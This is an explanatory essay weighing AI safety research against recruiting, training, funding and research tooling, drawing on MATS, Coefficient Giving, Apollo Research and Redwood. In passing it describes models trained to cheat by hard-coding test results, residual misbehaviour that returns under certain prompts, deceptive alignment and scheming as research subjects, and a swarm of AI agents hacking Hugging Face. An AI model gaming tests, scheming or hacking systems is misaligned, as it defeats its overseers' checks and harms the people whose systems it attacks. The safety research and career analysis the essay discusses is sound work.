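# Research, Tools or Organisations: Which Work Does Most for AI Safety?

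## What "direct" and "meta" work mean in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their developers did not intend. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Some of them run experiments on AI models. Others train the people who run experiments, write their software, raise their money or run their offices. People in the field disagree about which of these jobs does most to lower the risk.

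Safety researchers study how models come to behave badly, how to detect it and how to prevent it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained language models on flawed data, such as programming answers that pass a visible test by hard-coding its result. When they added an instruction to each training prompt asking for that cheat, and left the instruction out afterwards, the models cheated less and still learned to program. A typical research tool is *Petri* (2025), free software that uses AI agents to probe another model across many scenarios. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed it and had run it on 14 leading models by its release. The best-known training programme is MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. In a notice on the mailing list DMANET (2026), MATS reported more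 than 500 researchers so far and said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Deployed safeguards include the limits on what Claude Opus 4.8 will do in cybersecurity. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about equal with them.

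### The vocabulary

Direct work, or object-level work, is work on the problem itself, which in this debate mostly means safety research or policy work. Meta work aims to help other people do direct work, through recruiting, training, funding and running organisations. Capacity building, or field-building, is meta work that increases how many people work on AI safety, how skilled they are or how well they are organised. Research tooling is software that researchers use to run, inspect or repeat experiments. Infrastructure is the broader category of shared systems that other work depends on, including research tooling, computing clusters, secure test environments, offices and support organisations.

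People in the field use these words loosely. 80,000 Hours includes both recruiting and research infrastructure in "fieldbuilding", whereas the EA Forum wiki entry *Field-building* covers advocacy, creating organisations and funding people but doesn't mention software. A claim about the value of field-building may therefore include tools or leave them out. The labels also fit activities better than they fit people. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic can spend most of her week on research and still train dozens of students. Similarly, MATS is a training programme, but its participants have co-authored more than 200 papers.

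Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. The 80% that MATS reports is not a counterfactual figure, since some of those alumni would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours does adjust for this in its estimate for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot accounts for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, however, and the total is proportional to it.

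Average impact is such a total divided by the number of people who produced it. BlueDot has a team of seven, so the average is about 14 careers each. Marginal impact is the effect of the next person or dollar. An eighth employee might add far fewer than 14 careers, or more if the team is badly short of staff. Anyone deciding where to work next needs the marginal figure, which is much harder to get.

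A multiplier is the direct work that a piece of meta or tooling work causes, divided by the direct work its makers could have done instead. Quoted multipliers depend heavily on the period they cover. If a researcher spends one year of a thirty-year career bringing an equally able friend into the field, and the friend then does research for thirty years, the multiplier for that one year is 30. Over the recruiter's whole career, the multiplier is a little less than 2, because the two of them do 59 years of research instead of the 30 she would have done alone. The "almost a factor of 2" in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) is a whole-career figure.

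### Close to the outcome, or large in effect

Someone who says that research has "more direct impact" than recruiting may mean that fewer causal steps lie between research and the outcome, or that research changes the outcome more. Neither claim implies the other.

The number of steps between someone's work and a reduction in risk does not determine how much difference the work makes. An engineer who maintains the filter that stops a chatbot from helping with cyberattacks works very close to the harm, but she prevents few attacks if attackers can switch to an equally capable model with no filter. Someone who approves a small grant is many steps away from any reduction in risk. Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. According to Bergal's summary of his career, he then paused his doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023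 and founded Apollo Research to test models for deceptive behaviour. The grant accounts for much of what Apollo has done since if Hobbhahn would have stayed in his doctorate without the money, but for very little if he would have switched anyway.

Each step in a long chain between a piece of work and its effect on AI safety can fail. That is a reason to estimate the effect rather than infer it from the number of steps.

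### From a funder to a lower risk

In the usual account of how funding improves AI safety, a funder pays an organisation, which trains a person or builds a tool. That person or tool contributes to a research finding, and because of the finding, an AI company or a government adopts a safeguard that lowers the risk.

| Link | Work that belongs there | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Grantmaking, advising donors | 5 |
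| Organisation | Founding, management, operations, offices | 4 |
| Trained person or tool | Courses, fellowships, mentoring; research software, test environments | 3 |
| Research finding | Experiments, theory, evaluations of models | 2 |
| Adopted safeguard | Engineering and security inside AI companies, policy work | 1 |
| Lower risk | The outcome itself | 0 |

Inoculation prompting, the training trick described above, illustrates the whole chain. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, is at the top. Its staff expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from their main partner, Good Ventures, in 2026, according to the recruiting appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its capacity-building team, where Asya Bergal works, gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and has funded MATS. Of the eleven people who wrote the inoculation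 paper, five were MATS scholars and two more were in Anthropic's own fellowship, according to the summary by Wichers and colleagues. But Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that another group studied the same technique at the same time and proposed its name, so the idea would very probably have been published without either programme.

Even when a finding is sound and a company adopts it, how far it has reduced the risk can remain unclear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. In their own small-scale experiments, the technique left some misbehaviour in place, which came back when a prompt resembled the training data.

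Real cases often skip a link in the chain or enter it at two points. Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4 led directly to its decision to deploy that model under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 Standard and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2. Petri enters the chain at two points. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers elsewhere, including some at the UK government's AI Security Institute, have used it in their own studies. Anthropic also says it has run Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), which places the tool close to the release decision.

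Sometimes the organisation matters more than any one of its papers. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then turned to two main outside groups. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The grants had paid for a team that was able to help, a benefit that is hard to record in a list of research findings.

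### Why research is indirect too

On this chain, research is two steps from the outcome, closer than recruiting. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI, went further in *AMA* (Christiano, 2021), a public question-and-answer thread. A participant asked him for the best examples of safety research that had reduced existential risk, wanting to know whether more technical research does good directly, works through second-order effects, or is mostly irrelevant.

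Christiano replied that direct and second-order effects are hard to tell apart. He argued that nobody will deploy today's algorithm as it stands, and that if it is any good, somebody would probably have developed it later anyway. He saw its main use as speeding up work on later algorithms and giving researchers practice at making that kind of progress. He thought most work has mostly indirect effects, in a broad sense of "indirect".

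He then turned to a question he could answer, which was what techniques the largest AI companies would use if a huge amount of computing power arrived overnight and pushed machine learning to a dangerous level. He named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, combined with the best evaluations available. He expected some help from adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs chosen to make it fail. He thought general arguments about how a model might deceive its developers would make people more likely to notice warning signs and pause. He saw a modest chance that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would catch a serious problem in time. He also thought the make-up of alignment teams and the governance of AI companies would both matter a good deal, though it is harder to trace either back to safety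 research.

The history of the first item on his list supports his view. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data meant to teach helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was chat data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It included no examples of a model using tools as an autonomous agent, and Anthropic later concluded that such gaps were largely to blame for Claude's misbehaviour in tests that cast it in that role. The method reached deployment, but much of the result was a new problem for researchers to solve.

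Christiano's argument about speed has held up less well. He was answering in 2021, when deployment of most of these ideas was still hypothetical, but inoculation prompting was in production use the same year Wichers and colleagues published it. Adoption still needs people inside AI companies. In the same thread, Christiano argued for strong teams there, partly because someone has to test big new ideas and adopt them, so hiring such people is part of how research has any effect.

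### Tools and recruits work differently

Trained people and tools share a row in the table, and 80,000 Hours counts both as fieldbuilding, but they add to the field's output in different ways. If that output is the number of researchers multiplied by what each produces in a year, recruiting raises the number of researchers and tools raise what each one produces. *Longtermists should work on AI* also lists community building and raising the productivity of people in direct work as separate entries among its careers.

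Petri is an example of the second mechanism. A researcher who builds an evaluation by hand has to set up environments, write test cases and program a scoring method, so she may have time to cover only a handful of behaviours. Petri automates much of this work without adding anyone to the field. MATS does add people, but they face the same engineering work as everyone else unless someone has built a tool for it.

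Because the two quantities multiply, each kind of work is worth more when the other has gone well. Software that saves every researcher a tenth of their time frees the equivalent of ten people in a field of 100, and of 100 people in a field of 1,000. Training and tools also need different resources. Training takes senior researchers' time, and MATS has needed more than 100 mentors for its 500 or so participants, according to figures in *Applying to MATS*. A tool needs users and someone to maintain it. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation.

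### Four positions

Disagreement about where the next capable person should go has settled into four positions.

- Capable people should do the research themselves, keeping what Issawiki's *How meta should AI safety be?*, a page of personal notes, calls an "eye on the ball".
- Recruiting people and building organisations does more, and Bergal holds that many marginal hires at the larger research and policy groups would achieve more by founding or helping to lead a capacity-building organisation.
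- Building research tools does more, because one good tool raises the output of everybody who uses it.
- Research is the wrong thing to multiply, since systems that people put to use in the world, such as tools that help governments or companies coordinate, can lower the risk without any research finding in between.

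## The case for doing the research itself

If nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, it seems natural for the most capable people to try to find out. Issa Rice, who keeps Issawiki, goes back and forth between two approaches to AI safety. One, which he calls "let's have nice things", is to make it pleasant and exciting to become a safety researcher, with clear teaching, good coaching, a wiki and regular conferences, and trust that a better community will do better work. The other is to focus narrowly on the problem. His reasons for the narrow focus are that there isn't much time and there aren't many capable people, so nearly all of them have to work on the problem itself.

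Neither reason is decisive. A shortage of capable people makes each researcher more valuable, but it also makes finding another one more valuable. A shortage of time weakens the case for work that is slow to produce results, though how much depends on how long is left. People who favour research have stronger arguments than these.

### Support work depends on research

Recruiting, funding and toolmaking lower the risk from AI only through the work they make possible. Research, in turn, lowers the risk only if it eventually produces findings that people can use. A field that put most of its effort into support would have little left for the research that produces those findings.

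Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, gave this worry its best-known form. Writing about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, he imagined a "Club Club" whose members meet only to discuss how to advertise the club and recruit more members. He also cited the saying that a person with six hours to chop down a tree should spend the first four sharpening the axe. That may be good advice, but sharpening for all six hours would leave no time to chop, and people doing meta work don't know how many hours they have.

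Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, made a similar complaint about the part of the movement most concerned with the long-run future. Phase 1 is acquiring resources and working out what to do, and Phase 2 is using the resources to do it. Work counts as Phase 2 if its effects would still be good for the world if the entire community disappeared, which rules out recruiting and fundraising. He guessed that less than 10% of the community's effort met this test, and thought this too low.

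But Cotton-Barratt also put almost all alignment research in Phase 1, because its main use was to tell later alignment researchers what to investigate. If preparation is worth nothing by itself, most alignment research in 2022 had the same weakness as recruiting. Some research has since moved closer to Phase 2. For example, any benefit inoculation prompting had for Anthropic's production models would remain even if the field ended.

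In a comment on the post, Aaron Scher doubted that Phase 2 work was better in the case of AI. Cotton-Barratt's example was an alignment textbook, which would be useful even without the community. Scher replied that something like fifty steps lie between such a textbook and a good outcome, and somebody still has to take them. He couldn't think of a Phase 2 alignment project that looked more promising than adding to the people, skills and ideas devoted to the problem.

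The larger difficulty is that other work's dependence on research shows only that some people must do research, not that the next person should. Suppose 600 people already do safety research. One more increases their number by about 0.17%, while someone who recruits two equally able researchers increases it by 0.33%, even though recruiting depends on research.

Whether the argument applies to the next person depends on whether support work already takes too large a share of the field. Wildeford was giving half of his donations to meta projects and half to direct ones, and he quoted with approval a speaker who divided his efforts the same way. A commenter pointed out that in 2014 donors had given about $40 million on the recommendations of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, while meta activities had received only a couple of million. An even split would have required far more meta work.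 Wildeford answered that his advice was for the forum's readers, who leaned towards meta work much more than donors in general did.

### What an exceptional researcher gives up

A better argument for a particular person to stay in research is that some researchers produce much more than others. If a few people do much of a field's best work, and someone can tell in advance that they are likely to be one of them, they give up a lot by leaving. Recruiting three people who turn out to be ordinary researchers won't make up for that loss.

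Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015), in *Does Quantity Make a Difference?*, measured how unevenly research output was spread among 48,000 researchers in Sweden, using papers from 2008 to 2011 and citations up to 2014. The most productive 6.3%, who each published more than eleven papers in the four years, wrote 37% of all the papers and 53% of those in the top 1% by citations.

Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers had the same distribution and together wrote 100 outstanding papers. The top 63 people would write 53 of these, or 0.84 each, and the other 937 would write 47, or 0.05 each. On average, each member of the top group would therefore write as many outstanding papers as 17 people outside it.

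However, few people know that they belong to the top group, and a recruit may belong to it too. The table shows how much these two facts matter if recruits are a random sample of the field, so that each has a 6.3% chance of being exceptional. A researcher outside the top group has an output of 1.

| Her chance of being in the top group | Her expected output | Recruits needed to replace her |
|---|---|---|
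| 6.3% (nothing known about her) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 16.8 | 8.4 |

A good recruiter could easily replace someone with a one-in-ten chance of being exceptional, who is worth only 1.3 average recruits, but would find it much harder to replace someone with an even chance. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much people can know about their own ability before they choose.

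According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), science offers the clearest evidence that exceptional output is partly predictable. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, predict later publications in mathematics. Early results also predict how much a scientist will publish over a lifetime, even after allowing for luck. This may be partly because research has many steps that all have to go right. If a project has twenty steps, a researcher who gets each one right 90% of the time finishes 12% of her projects, while one who gets each right 95% of the time finishes 36%, about three times as many. 80,000 Hours concludes that moving from the 80th percentile of ability in a field to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times.

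The Swedish figures probably exaggerate the gap, though, partly because they give every co-author full credit for a paper. When van den Besselaar and Sandström divided the credit among co-authors, the top group's share of outstanding papers fell from 53% to 46.8%, which lowers the ratio from 17 to 13. The sample also includes many people who barely publish. In medicine and the life sciences, 41% of the researchers had a single paper in four years, and we learn little about the gap between two full-time researchers by comparing a top researcher with them.

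The gap is smaller among people who stay in science. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd used a fitted model to estimate that among scientists with long careers, the most prolific 1% write 4% of the papers and the most cited 1% receive about 7% of the citations. On average, the most prolific 1% each write about four times as many papers as the others. The top 1% in jobs such as cooking produce nearly as large a share of output, at 3.7%.

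Output in the Swedish data is much less concentrated than Derek de Solla Price's rule predicts. In 1963 he proposed that half of all scientific papers come from the square root of the number of authors. That would be about 220 of the 48,000 Swedish researchers, but even the 3,000 most productive wrote only 37% of the papers. Price built on Lotka's law, which says that the number of authors who write *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number who write one. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) calls that law too simple because it ignores differences between subjects and changes in a person's productivity over time.

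Citations also overstate how much the field would lose without its best researcher. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review observed that scientists tend to cite the same paper even when the next best one is nearly as good. Another commenter argued that if a funder backs someone slightly worse than the best researcher, the work will probably be almost as good, and the best researcher can still use it. Inoculation prompting looks like an example, since two groups studied it at the same time.

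After their review, Daniel and Todd were a little less confident that people can predict very large differences in output, but they still think it is often reasonable to act as though such differences exist in expert work. Nobody has shown that the pattern in mathematics or medicine holds in AI safety, where the output that matters is lower risk rather than papers.

When a few researchers produce much of a field's output, that is also a reason to recruit. 80,000 Hours advises employers in such fields to invest heavily in advertising and selection because exceptional people are so valuable. A recruiter who finds one top researcher adds as much as she would by being one. The uneven output is a persuasive reason to do research for someone with strong evidence of unusual ability, such as good early results, but it gives most other people little reason to prefer research.

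### Good research attracts researchers

Doing research may also bring people into the field, since able people want to join a field where others are making progress and will trust a good result more than an advertisement. If so, a researcher may not have to choose between doing the work and enlarging the field.

Wildeford gives the example of GiveWell, which put little into outreach or marketing and concentrated on doing its research well. It still attracted donors, including a large foundation. GiveWell credited much of its most valuable publicity to enthusiastic people who had sought it out. It thought that better research, together with its audience's understanding of that research, had mattered most to its growth. Cotton-Barratt similarly expects "demonstrated wins" to attract some people to join.

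GiveWell is an awkward example for the research-first position, because its research tells donors which charities to support. Wildeford acknowledges that people usually class it as a meta organisation. Its history is good evidence that quality can do more for growth than marketing, but a training programme or a software team could also put quality before marketing. It is also a single success, and organisations that did excellent research and stayed small don't appear in the comparison.

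Inoculation prompting shows how one result can lead to further research by others. Any group able to train a small language model could test the technique, as Dubiński and colleagues did when they found its limits. Newcomers can see from this work that a small team can answer some of the field's questions. But the people who took up the question were already researchers, so this example is weak evidence that findings bring in newcomers.

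Most of the original paper's authors came from MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, and the project gave them a real problem to learn on. MATS could not run without experienced mentors, who can only come from people who have spent years doing research. Some of today's research therefore builds the capacity to train people later.

In a reply to Wildeford, Stefan Schubert accepted that direct work is useful for recruiting because its value is much easier to explain than that of meta work. But he thought the effect wears off quickly, since another good example adds little once a movement has a few to point to. One convincing result might have changed how outsiders saw all of AI safety when the field was tiny, but now that it is much larger, the case for another paper probably has to rest on its findings.

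### Research shows what is worth multiplying

Recruiters need to know which skills the field lacks, and toolmakers need to know which experiments researchers will want to run. They learn this largely from research. For example, Anthropic found that chat-based safety training had left gaps in Claude 4. A toolmaker who knew this would build simulated tasks for agents rather than more chat questions, and a recruiter would look for people who could help.

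Howie, a commenter on Shah's *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (2016), which extended Wildeford's list of objections to meta work, made the general argument. He thought a community might learn more if more of its members did object-level work. Such work may give people quicker feedback on their mistakes and build networks around a particular problem. Becoming an expert in one area may also be the best way to understand the world in general, which is how liberal arts colleges justify making students choose a major. Howie asked whether, in ten years, a community would rather have people with a decade of experience in meta work or a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer.

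He added that the most valuable kinds of capital may be specific to a cause. By capital he meant assets such as graduate degrees and professional networks, which take years to build and sometimes require working directly on the problem. Another commenter compared a movement that recruits too early to a company that hires lots of people before working out its business model.

These comments were about promoting effective altruism in the abstract, which is how Shah defined meta work. They apply less well to programmes that already specialise in AI safety, such as MATS, where participants learn about the problem by doing research on it. Howie also left open whether a community learns faster by teaching its members or by recruiting people who already have the knowledge.

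Not everyone who uses research knowledge has to produce it. A recruiter can regularly read papers and talk to researchers, which takes far less time than a research career. If most teams want similar people, such as hard workers who are very good at mathematics or programming, knowing more about the teams' experiments may not change whom the recruiter approaches. That knowledge matters more to someone choosing which tool to build or which research topics to fund.

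Howie's point about capital is most useful to people at the start of their careers. A researcher who later moves into training or management brings her technical knowledge and contacts with her. Someone who has spent five years organising courses may find it much harder to move into research, because the methods will have changed and she will have no results of her own to show. Trying research first keeps more options open, but it delays any recruiting the researcher does later and leaves her recruits fewer years to contribute.

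## The case for recruiting people and building organisations

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal argues that bringing an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career will usually achieve more than spending the same time on research. In the earlier example, where one year of recruiting leads to thirty years of research, the recruiter achieves more than she would by doing research that year if her chance of success is better than one in thirty.

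Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how valuable the recruiter's own research would have been and how easily she can recruit people as able as herself. A researcher worth eight of her likely recruits would need a better than one-in-four chance of success.

Most of Bergal's evidence is about persuasion. Her team's surveys and interviews convinced her that programmes that are easy to run regularly change people's career choices, though she grants that these choices might seem too chaotic to influence on purpose. One of her interviewees, Neel Nanda, had been fairly sure he would go into finance. In his second year at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers, and put him in touch with people already working in the field. He later came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street, did a year of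 safety internships instead, and is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

If the call was decisive, it was worth most of a career. Other influences were much smaller. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped her up by about six months, though knowing them also led to a summer fellowship. Sixty such gains would equal one thirty-year career. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked her interviewees, so their stories show that programmes can change careers but not how often they do.

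### Who should move, according to Bergal

Bergal says that many marginal hires at places such as Apollo, Redwood, the AI evaluation group METR and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding or helping to lead a capacity-building organisation. She has in mind people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject.

She also says that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, and that people could make a variety of plausible cases. Her recommendation rests on her intuitions and those of her colleagues. Evidence that programmes change careers doesn't fill that gap, because it doesn't show how much a promising researcher would have achieved through her own research.

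When she joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity building. She moved to capacity building full time partly because that team seemed several times more effective, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities to fund technical research are significantly better than they were then, but she still considers capacity building massively underrated.

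Bergal funds this work, and she wrote partly to attract more people to it. Her team's grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Of the four people she quotes in support, two are her colleagues and two work at Redwood, which Coefficient Giving also funds. 80,000 Hours agrees with her that many people in direct roles should switch, but it receives money from her team and thanks her for comments on its guide. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. But a funder sees the results of many projects, and Bergal chose this job because she already believed in the work.

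### How capacity building changes what people do

Books, blogs and videos can reach people organisers have never met. Ryan Kidd was doing a physics doctorate in Australia when he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. It convinced him that AI was the most pressing of these threats, and he now directs MATS. But Bergal warns that a few successes get most of the attention, and that most content producers should expect a modest audience.

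Local groups give newcomers company and encouragement. Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard before it had a formal AI safety club, but seven to ten students met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk. He joined them, and organisers made sure he applied for training programmes. He went on to run the club and now works on alignment at OpenAI. But student groups can collapse quickly, and 80,000 Hours says they need strong organisers to survive.

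A training programme can bring in people whose skills the field wasn't using. The Tarbell Fellowship, for example, teaches writers about AI and pays them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. 80,000 Hours values it because it creates new ways to contribute, whereas another research course might only increase competition for existing jobs.

Events introduce newcomers to people who can offer them something to do. In 2022 Max Nadeau, then a student, went to Impact Generator, a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks. He then interned at Redwood, and now works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. Bergal finds that events, unlike content, can have a sizeable effect without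 being exceptionally good, which makes them a safer choice for most organisers. She suspects that meeting others at the same stage makes people see changing careers as a real possibility.

Shared offices allow such meetings to happen all year. Constellation houses several safety organisations and runs fellowships and workshops in the same building, and Wu lists the chance to visit among the things that mattered most to him. Constellation's effects are harder to trace than those of a course because nobody keeps a record of useful informal conversations.

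New organisations turn trained people into teams and create jobs for others. MATS started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Yet *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives founders little recognition unless they do research, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations.

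### How Apollo Research began

Apollo Research studies "scheming", the term *About Apollo* uses for an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Hobbhahn's account of how he came to found the organisation includes most of these kinds of support.

Hobbhahn had wanted to work on AI safety for years. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence, and he later studied machine learning to prepare for the work. He still worried about whether AI safety was a responsible way to earn a living. In July 2022 he received the grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The grant record, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists $30,103 for nine months of research alongside his doctorate. He told Bergal that the money left him with "no excuse anymore", and that knowing someone thought he was worth a bet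 motivated him.

He then joined the winter 2022–23 MATS programme, which had 58 participants and 17 mentors and ran for six weeks online, then two months in Berkeley. It gave him time to run experiments and develop a research plan. He concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and that nobody was building tests for it.

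Hobbhahn also found colleagues at MATS. He says in *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile on the MATS website, that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Founders need to know and trust each other, and it is hard to find people who have similar research plans and are enjoyable to work with. At MATS he could get to know the other participants and watch their research progress before anyone had to commit. His mentor, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and others in the Bay Area encouraged him to try, even though the organisation might well fail. Donors provided the starting capital, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, lists a $2,178,700 grant to Apollo.

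Apollo now tests models for AI companies before release. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the models whose system cards include Apollo's evaluations. If Hobbhahn is right that Apollo depended on MATS, a few months of training led to work that companies use to assess new models.

This is strong evidence that a training programme can help someone found an organisation, but weaker evidence for the argument about the talented friend. MATS did not persuade Hobbhahn to care about AI safety, as he had already been preparing for the field for seven years. His case is also one of the programme's greatest successes, which MATS chose for its own website. Most of the other 57 participants did not found anything comparable, although one, Jesse Hoogland, started the research organisation Timaeus.

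### MATS and Redwood

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represent two philosophies for increasing technical safety research. Redwood employs researchers for its own projects, whereas MATS trains them for the field. Shlegeris finds it very unclear which approach has done more. He thinks MATS looks at least competitive, since it has helped to produce a huge amount of research that he is glad exists. He said that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity".

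The admission carries some weight because Shlegeris leads the research organisation in the comparison. But he is judging with hindsight: people who considered joining a student project in 2021 could not know that it would become MATS, and the comparison leaves out the projects that faded away. He was more cautious about Bergal's broader claim. He didn't know how many of the marginal hires she had in mind could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it.

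MATS and Redwood also depend on each other. Adam Kaufman did his MATS placement at Redwood, enjoyed it so much that he took time off from university, and has worked there ever since. MATS found Redwood an employee, but only because Redwood had researchers who could supervise him.

This kind of dependence leads Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, to want researchers to do more capacity building themselves, alongside their research. He agrees with Bergal that the field does too little of it. Kaufman's story supports his view too. Kaufman met Shlegeris at a retreat for Harvard's AI safety club, and thinks that a conversation in a hot tub there probably led to his job. The conversation took hardly any of Shlegeris's research time, so he gave up little by recruiting. A student organiser could not have taken his place, because Kaufman needed to meet someone who did the work.

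Greenblatt's approach suits mentoring, talks and retreats, which researchers can fit around their own projects. It doesn't fill the post of chief executive at Constellation, for which Bergal was trying to find someone when she wrote. Someone also has to organise the retreats where researchers meet students, and running a programme with hundreds of participants is a full-time job.

### How recruiting can do harm

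Recruits reduce the risk only if they do useful work, and a bad recruiting effort can leave the field worse off. Bergal acknowledges that capacity building can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, and empower people who go on to damage the field. 80,000 Hours adds that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but says that those who never get involved are hard to survey.

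Another complaint is that training programmes produce more researchers than the field can employ. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd accepts the concern but answers that some alumni attract funding for their projects and hire others. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of the extension's participants were working full time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations, compared with 33% doing independent research. By December 2024, 17% had not found employment.

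A more serious worry is that trainees will go on to advance AI capabilities, making AI systems more powerful. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of people from the first four MATS programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% described their current work as some kind of alignment research and one person (1.4%) described it as capabilities work, although the report elsewhere mentions three alumni who selected capabilities work. More than half of those eligible did not answer, and people who had moved to capabilities may have been less keen to tell a safety programme. A commenter on Bergal's post who refers to MATS alumni as "our alumni" gives a less favourable ratio of eight in safety roles for every one in capabilities.

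Even that ratio could be very good. Another commenter supposes there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. By this measure, a programme does harm only if more than ten of every eleven recruits go into capabilities.

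The ratio is the right measure if the main danger is that safety research falls behind. But if the world mainly needs more time to prepare, the 500 new capabilities researchers do harm however many others join the safety side. Job titles can mislead too, because some research meant to make AI safer also makes it easier to sell.

Oliver Habryka had this worry when he and Ben Pace closed a large shared office in Berkeley in March 2023. Their organisation, Lightcone, had opened it in August 2021 for people working on AI safety and related causes. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reports that some 500 to 600 people used it, and that rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Habryka had assumed that the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it grow would do good. He had come to doubt this even before the cryptocurrency exchange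 FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and had defrauded his customers.

Habryka suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano had listed first among useful safety methods, had removed an obstacle to selling AI and so brought in a great deal of investment. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, an office that helped everyone in the community might be speeding up the development of the technology it was supposed to guard against.

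Pace had other reasons too. He thought many newcomers to the wider community were looking for an interesting, well-paid job rather than acting on a deep concern. In the final year he had invited people mostly for their good standing in the community, including many whose work he did not admire. He saw few new collaborations except between people who already knew each other well, which counts against the main argument for shared offices.

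Habryka and Pace responded to the problem by choosing more carefully whom to support, rather than by giving up on shared spaces. They went on to run Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events and charges for its use. It has about 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff, whereas more than 100 people had long-term access to the old offices.

On Bergal's post, a commenter argued that if capacity building is responsible for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it has probably done much more harm than good. Bergal appears to have replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk as a benefit. Without that movement, she thinks, the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them and less time to prepare usefully. In the post, she judges the overall record very positive even after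 allowing for Bankman-Fried, but gives no estimate that others could check.

Her reply is more convincing about future recruits than past ones. So much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons that a few more recruits can speed up its development only slightly, even if earlier ones made a large difference. A person choosing a career in 2026 has to weigh that smaller effect, not the earlier one.

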